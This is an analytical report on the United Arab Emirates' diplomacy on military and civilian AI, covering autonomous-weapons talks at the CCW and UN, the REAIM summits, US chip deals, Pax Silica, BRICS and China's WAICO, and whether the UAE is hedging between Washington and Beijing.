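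In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair kept a running draft, which gradually gained support. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 70 members of the CCW, a majority of its membership. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives these figures and also reports that 130 states supported a binding instrument in general.

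The UAE has not been prominent in this work. Automated Decision Research's list of the delegations that spoke most often at the March 2026 experts' session includes Pakistan, Singapore and Türkiye but not the UAE. Small delegations often leave such debates to a regional group, so the UAE's absence from the list is better evidence of low activity than of opposition.

The experts finished in early September. Some 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, which Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners thought the leading countries were delaying progress.

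### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

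*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to that proposal. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which usually mark wording that delegations disagree on. On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone there seemed able to explain. The majority then gave up the protocol in stages and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. In the draft on screen at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but its legal force was now undecided. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

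The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its chair, Julien Thöni, said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that the work should take about two years, and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target. Diplomats will therefore draft an instrument, but they have not agreed whether it will be a treaty, and Russia or the United States can still insist at the end that it should not be. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, naming Russia and the United States.

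The UAE's position that week is unclear. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but it is unconfirmed whether the UAE was one of them. It may well have been, since 98 is about three quarters of the states taking part and the UAE had voted for the Assembly's last two resolutions. However, its early abstentions and low profile in the expert group suggest otherwise. Its acceptance of the final decision is not evidence either way, because every member present accepted it, including Russia and the states that had wanted a treaty.

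### The REAIM summits

Governments have also discussed the subject outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague (2023), South Korea the second in Seoul (2024) and Spain the third in A Coruña (2026). The summits cover military AI in general as well as autonomous weapons. Governments endorse non-binding documents at them, as they do at the civilian AI summits.

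By July 2026, 45 states had endorsed the third summit's outcome, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), according to the Spanish government's list of supporters. The UAE was not on the list, nor were Saudi Arabia, the United States and China. Morocco was the only Arab state listed.

The UAE's absence from the voluntary A Coruña document is more notable than most governments' would be, because it endorsed the declarations of all four civilian summits. Not endorsing the document had no consequences for the UAE in Geneva or New York. States evidently treat REAIM and the UN votes as separate decisions, since Türkiye endorsed the document after abstaining on all three Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, while the UAE did nearly the reverse. Governments can add their names late, so the UAE's absence is not necessarily a final refusal.

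### What Emirati diplomats have said

The UAE made its most useful public statement on military AI at an informal meeting of Security Council members in April 2025. France, Greece and South Korea organised the meeting under the "Arria formula", which lets Council members invite outside speakers and discuss a subject without having to agree on a result. Ambassador Mohamed Abushahab called AI a "force multiplier" that could improve military awareness and "complement human decision-making". He said AI tools can analyse large amounts of data, assess threats quickly and suggest strategic and tactical solutions.

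Abushahab was talking mainly about UN peacekeeping. A mission might use such a system to compare satellite images with patrol reports and warn that an armed group is approaching a village. The mission's commander would then decide whether to send troops. Abushahab said that AI for peace operations must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and must not perpetuate bias. He also warned that people could use AI to spread false information about peacekeepers. He thought more international cooperation and training would help, and mentioned a course on cybersecurity and cyber diplomacy that the UAE had held for women in November 2024.

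"Complement" suggests that a person should stay involved, but not how much that person must do. An officer who has ten minutes to check a suggested target against other evidence is making a decision, while one who has to approve a new target every few seconds is probably just confirming the computer's choice. Supporters of a treaty try to capture this difference with the phrase "meaningful human control". Abushahab did not say whether a person must approve each use of force. He was speaking about peacekeeping, so it would be unfair to treat his statement as the UAE's full position on weapons.

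The United Arab Emirates (2025) did not mention autonomous weapons or military AI in the First Committee's general debate in October 2025, though it called for strong rules against cyberattacks and for preventing an arms race in space. Its delegate, Fatema Yousef, aligned the country with the statements of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. These alignments are weak evidence of its views on autonomous weapons, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to all three groups and voted differently on the subject seven weeks later.

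### The UAE as a maker of drones

The UAE also builds and sells the kind of technology these talks cover. In late 2025 EDGE, an Emirati defence group of 25 companies, announced a joint venture with Anduril, an American maker of autonomous military systems. Its first product is Omen, an aircraft that can hover and then cruise, and the UAE is to take the first 50. In an opinion piece, *Congress Must Review an Autonomous Weapons Deal Between UAE and US Companies* (2025), Mohamed Suliman argues that such weapons could prolong wars in the region by reaching militias and governments that the UAE supports.

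A producer might prefer weak rules because a treaty might require it to redesign a product or give up some of its customers. Most supporters of a treaty want to ban weapons that work without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. It is unclear how far such a treaty would apply to Omen, because "autonomous" in its description refers to the aircraft. If a person chooses its targets, the treaty might barely affect it, and Suliman's concern about who receives it would be a matter for export controls.

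The UAE also has something to gain from strict rules. In January 2022, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three people. The UAE is a small, rich country with exposed airports and oil facilities, so it has good reason to want autonomous weapons kept away from armed groups. The Assembly named the spread of these weapons to non-state groups as one of the dangers in its 2023 resolution.

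The UAE's votes do not simply follow its commercial interest. It moved from abstaining to voting yes while its drone industry was expanding, and it supported the most demanding of the three resolutions within weeks of the Anduril announcement. But those votes carried little commercial risk. As long as Russia and the United States are willing to block a treaty in Geneva, the UAE can support the majority in New York without giving up a sale. The criticism is therefore more convincing about what the UAE has avoided than about what it has done. It is not publicly known to have used its veto, but it has not endorsed a specific limit on its own weapons either. Avoiding such a commitment will become harder as states draft the CCW instrument over the next two years.

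The Emirati government does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. It denies arming Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, the militia at the centre of most accusations about Emirati weapons. Emirati publications openly praise the industry. Al Jundi's *UAE Leads the World in Autonomous Systems and Shaping the Future* attributes the country's position to long-term planning and investment. *UAE strengthens global role in autonomous and unmanned systems development*, a state news agency article republished by Mayyeri, argues that autonomous vehicles, aircraft and ships improve safety and efficiency, and that Abu Dhabi's trade shows promote a global dialogue on new technology. It also says that the industry's products "open new markets", the commercial interest that critics expect the UAE to protect.

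## How the UAE positions itself between the United States and China

Observers often describe the UAE as hedging between the United States and China, keeping useful ties with both so as not to depend wholly on either. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says "We are not hedging" in a statement quoted in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a UAE Embassy page arguing for Emirati access to American technology. The agreements the UAE has joined mostly support his claim. Its conduct in international forums is less clear, and since 2025 it has differed from Washington there more often than from Beijing.

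### What the UAE wants from each power

The UAE's AI plans depend on specialised chips that it cannot make itself. Companies use many thousands of them to train and run large models. The most advanced come from American designers such as Nvidia, and the US government controls their export. The UAE also wants partners to help build and run its data centres, and these include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The UAE and the United States have close defence ties, and the United States has named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026).

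China is one of the UAE's largest trading partners, and Emirati mobile operators built their 5G networks partly with equipment from Huawei. Chinese developers also release capable AI models that anyone can download. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open Qwen model and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. China is also an influential partner among developing countries, and the goodwill of those countries is useful to the UAE because it wants to host summits and co-chair UN meetings.

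The UAE has more reason to accept conditions from the United States than from China, because the United States can stop future chip shipments and Chinese suppliers probably could not replace those chips at the same quality and scale. Emirati engineers can keep using Chinese models they have already downloaded, though China could withhold future ones. The Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading models, according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

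### What Washington asked for in return

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024, G42's investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Two months later, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership, along with an agreement that set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The companies developed the agreement in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The order of events suggests that the deal required G42 to give up its Chinese hardware and investments.

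The US and UAE governments signed an AI partnership in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It allows American companies to export advanced chips to their own operations in the UAE and to trusted Emirati organisations, provided they meet stricter security requirements. Its main project is a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 500 megawatts due in 2026. Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived.

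Washington wants to know who is using the chips as well as where they are, because customers can rent computing power over the internet. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip could still rent time on one in Abu Dhabi, perhaps through a subsidiary in a third country. G42 is therefore testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. It tracks every job on the cluster, down to the individual tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes), and checks that only authorised customers are using the chips. American officials can see this information in real time instead of waiting for an audit. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, described the system as voluntary.

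The UAE has not accepted anything this intrusive at the AI summits or the UN. The system can show who used the chips, but it does not test what the resulting model can do, which is what worried the ministers in Seoul. A fully authorised customer could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the system might not flag it.

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into export group A:5, a list of trusted countries to which American companies can export many controlled goods more easily. The US Commerce Department cited the UAE's status as a defence partner and its "support in advancing US national security interests". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the change followed Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. Neither explanation involves the UAE's positions on AI governance. The United States seems to have rewarded security cooperation, and is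 not publicly known to have tied chip access to how the UAE votes.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. It held its first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, and the UAE joined on 14 January 2026. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates* (Al Otaiba, 2026) presented the decision to join as strengthening the technology partnership with the United States. It also said that such initiatives help keep innovation open and protect it with strong safeguards.

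In the declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, the members promise to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They also intend to act together against dumping and state-backed overcapacity. The declaration does not name China, but the United States often makes these complaints about it.

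The most awkward promise for the UAE is to "build and deploy only trusted information networks" that are free from the control of such countries or entities. The promise covers data centres, fibre-optic cables and telecoms systems. G42 had already given up Chinese hardware, so the part on data centres required little change from the company. The Huawei equipment in Emirati mobile networks would be harder to defend if Washington applied the promise to existing systems, though "build and deploy" suggests members were thinking mainly of new ones.

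The second summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The Emirati delegation included Omran Sharaf and representatives of G42 and MGX, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Sharaf's office had helped write the UAE's international AI policy, so this time the foreign ministry's AI officials were directly involved in an important technology agreement. Minister of State Saeed Al Hajeri, who led the delegation, promised support through investments and shared projects, according to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

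Ten countries joined Pax Silica that week, bringing the total to 24, not counting the European Union and Taiwan. Helberg announced "Pax Pass", a scheme to speed up members' shipments of valuable AI goods through Panama with advance approval and cargo checks. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that the war with Iran had halted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks and put supply chains at risk.

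The UAE was also one of 35 signatories of a joint statement on AI opportunities. The signatories agreed to cooperate on chips, energy and critical minerals, and to look into jointly exporting complete AI systems, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Some signatories, including Bahrain, had not formally joined Pax Silica.

The statement also commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This fits Al Olama's preference for governing the uses of AI rather than the technology, but it fits less well with the UAE's promise to promote "checkpoints within AI tools" or its support at the UN for testing before deployment. These commitments do not necessarily conflict, because a government could still require a few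 demanding tests of the most powerful models and regulate everything else lightly. But Emirati officials who wanted mandatory tests would now have to explain to Washington why the tests were not strict regulation.

### BRICS and the Chinese initiatives

The UAE joined BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, in January 2024. The BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. It gives the UN the central role and calls for respect for national sovereignty and fair access for developing countries. The UAE supported the statement as a member, but this is weak evidence of its own views, as joining a UN consensus would be, because the leaders issued the statement collectively. The UAE also had little reason to object, since it had already backed most of the same ideas in the Global Digital Compact.

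China also leads a UN Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which it launched with Zambia in late 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the UAE is a member. The UAE sponsored China's General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, but the United States did too, so sponsorship is not evidence of membership.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most ambitious Chinese project. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its members plan to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work. WAICO is more of a formal organisation than Pax Silica because it has a council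 that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out.

The UAE was not among WAICO's founders or the eight countries that joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 members, and Oman is the only Gulf monarchy. *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026), from Oman's Foreign Ministry, confirms that Oman signed as a founder. Xinhua reported from Abu Dhabi that Emirati experts and academics welcomed the organisation on the day of the signing, but they were not speaking for the government.

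Seven BRICS members had joined WAICO, China's AI organisation, by early August: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. The UAE, Egypt and India had not. The UAE and India belong instead to Pax Silica, the American group, so BRICS membership evidently does not require a country to join WAICO or prevent it from joining Pax Silica.

The United States may soon make the choice more explicit. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or in what final form. Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both groups. The UAE would apparently have nothing to give up unless the United States also objected to BRICS, which covers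 much more than AI.

China holds that countries should not have to choose between it and the United States. In a paper for a UN meeting in July, its government wrote that all states have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). This principle would let the UAE keep its American chips without offending Beijing, so its absence from WAICO may have done little harm to its relations with China.

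### How the three governments voted and what they endorsed

If the UAE simply followed either the United States or China, its positions in international forums should match that country's whenever the two powers disagree. The table covers six occasions when they took different positions, and REAIM 2026, where neither endorsed the outcome.

| Occasion | United States | China | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
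| Autonomous weapons vote, December 2023 | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Autonomous weapons vote, December 2024 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Autonomous weapons vote, December 2025 | No | Abstained | Yes |
| REAIM summit outcome, 2026 | Not on list | Not on list | Not on list |
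| Vote on the Scientific Panel's members, February 2026 | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The UAE sided with the United States against China twice, both times in 2024. It sided with China against the United States in 2023 and again in Paris, and probably did so in the vote on the panel. In December 2025 it agreed with neither. All three governments endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.

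The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024 and against its successor a year later. The UAE voted for both, even though it signed an AI partnership with the United States and cooperated more closely with it on chips in the twelve months between the votes.

These votes still reveal little about the UAE's loyalties, because most governments voted the same way, assuming the UAE did vote for the panel. Counting abstentions, about 93 percent of participating states voted in favour in the December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, and about 97 percent did in the vote on the panel.

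Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain are also American partners and belong to Pax Silica, but none of them voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained, according to the United Nations. If a yes vote were a sign of distance from Washington, they would be hedging too. Among Pax Silica's early members, only Israel joined the United States in voting no.

A country's vote is more informative when it departs from a large majority, since the government needs some reason to stand apart. The UAE's clearest case is from 2023, when it was one of only eleven states to abstain in a General Assembly vote. China also abstained, but so did Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran and Israel were hardly coordinating with each other, so states can take the same rare position for different reasons, and the UAE was not necessarily coordinating with China.

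Membership of the two AI groups is better evidence of the UAE's position than any of these votes, because most countries have joined neither group, the benefits go mainly to members, and Washington is considering making its own group exclusive. The UAE joined the American group within five weeks of that group's first summit and had not joined the Chinese one by August 2026.

### Hedging, alignment or standing

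The argument that the UAE is hedging rests on its wide range of ties. It belongs to BRICS and Pax Silica, it has sponsored both American and Chinese resolutions, and two of its leading AI institutions built a model with Chinese software and American hardware. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues more generally that states manage their dependencies across the whole AI supply chain instead of choosing sides. In her view, WAICO and Pax Silica recruit from different levels of that chain, not from rival ideological camps.

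The idea of hedging describes the UAE's use of software rather well. It is less convincing for chips, where hedging would mean keeping a second supplier in case the first cut the UAE off. G42 did nearly the opposite when it gave up Chinese hardware to secure American supplies. Kazakhstan's membership of both groups is a better example of hedging in AI diplomacy.

Al Otaiba offers another explanation: "We made a choice." Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whose 2025 Foreign Policy article the embassy also quotes, predicted that AI infrastructure in the Gulf would be "commercially and technically aligned with American firms". He thought it could help American AI spread faster than China's in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Both men were advocates. Al Otaiba represents a government that wants more chips, and Soliman was arguing that the United States should build data centres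 in the Gulf. But the UAE has backed up Al Otaiba's claim with sacrifices, including the sale of G42's Chinese investments and the monitoring of its chips.

The UAE sides with the United States on technology, but that alone does not explain why it endorsed the Paris statement or supported the UN panel after Washington had turned against them. In international forums it stays broadly neutral between the United States and China, though when they disagree it usually supports the text rather than abstaining. It seems to treat these texts as having little to do with its chip supply, and so far Washington has given it no obvious reason to think otherwise.

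A third possibility is that the UAE mainly wants recognition as a country that matters in AI. Becoming a global leader in AI is one of its government's stated aims, and it will host the 2028 summit. Middle East AI News saw the UAE's early entry into Pax Silica as an attempt to shape the rules before others fixed them. G42 has also pitched its monitoring framework, which meets an American condition, as a model for other members. If they adopted it, the framework would also be an Emirati contribution to the group.

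The UAE's desire for prestige explains why it appears in so many forums, but not why it stayed out of WAICO. Founding membership would have given it a place at a ceremony with Xi Jinping and Guterres, as it did for Oman. The UAE also did not endorse the REAIM outcome, although that would have been an easy way to look responsible. It seems to seek prestige mostly when this does not endanger its access to American technology or restrict its armed forces.

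The record therefore best fits a UAE that aligns with the United States on hardware but acts independently in international forums, and its pursuit of standing helps explain how it uses that independence. The UAE could still move closer to hedging without joining WAICO. The organisation's council can grant observer status to any non-member state, and the objection in the American draft letter covers only "membership" of rival initiatives. As an observer, the UAE could follow China's work and keep its place in Pax Silica, as long as Washington accepted the distinction between observing and membership.
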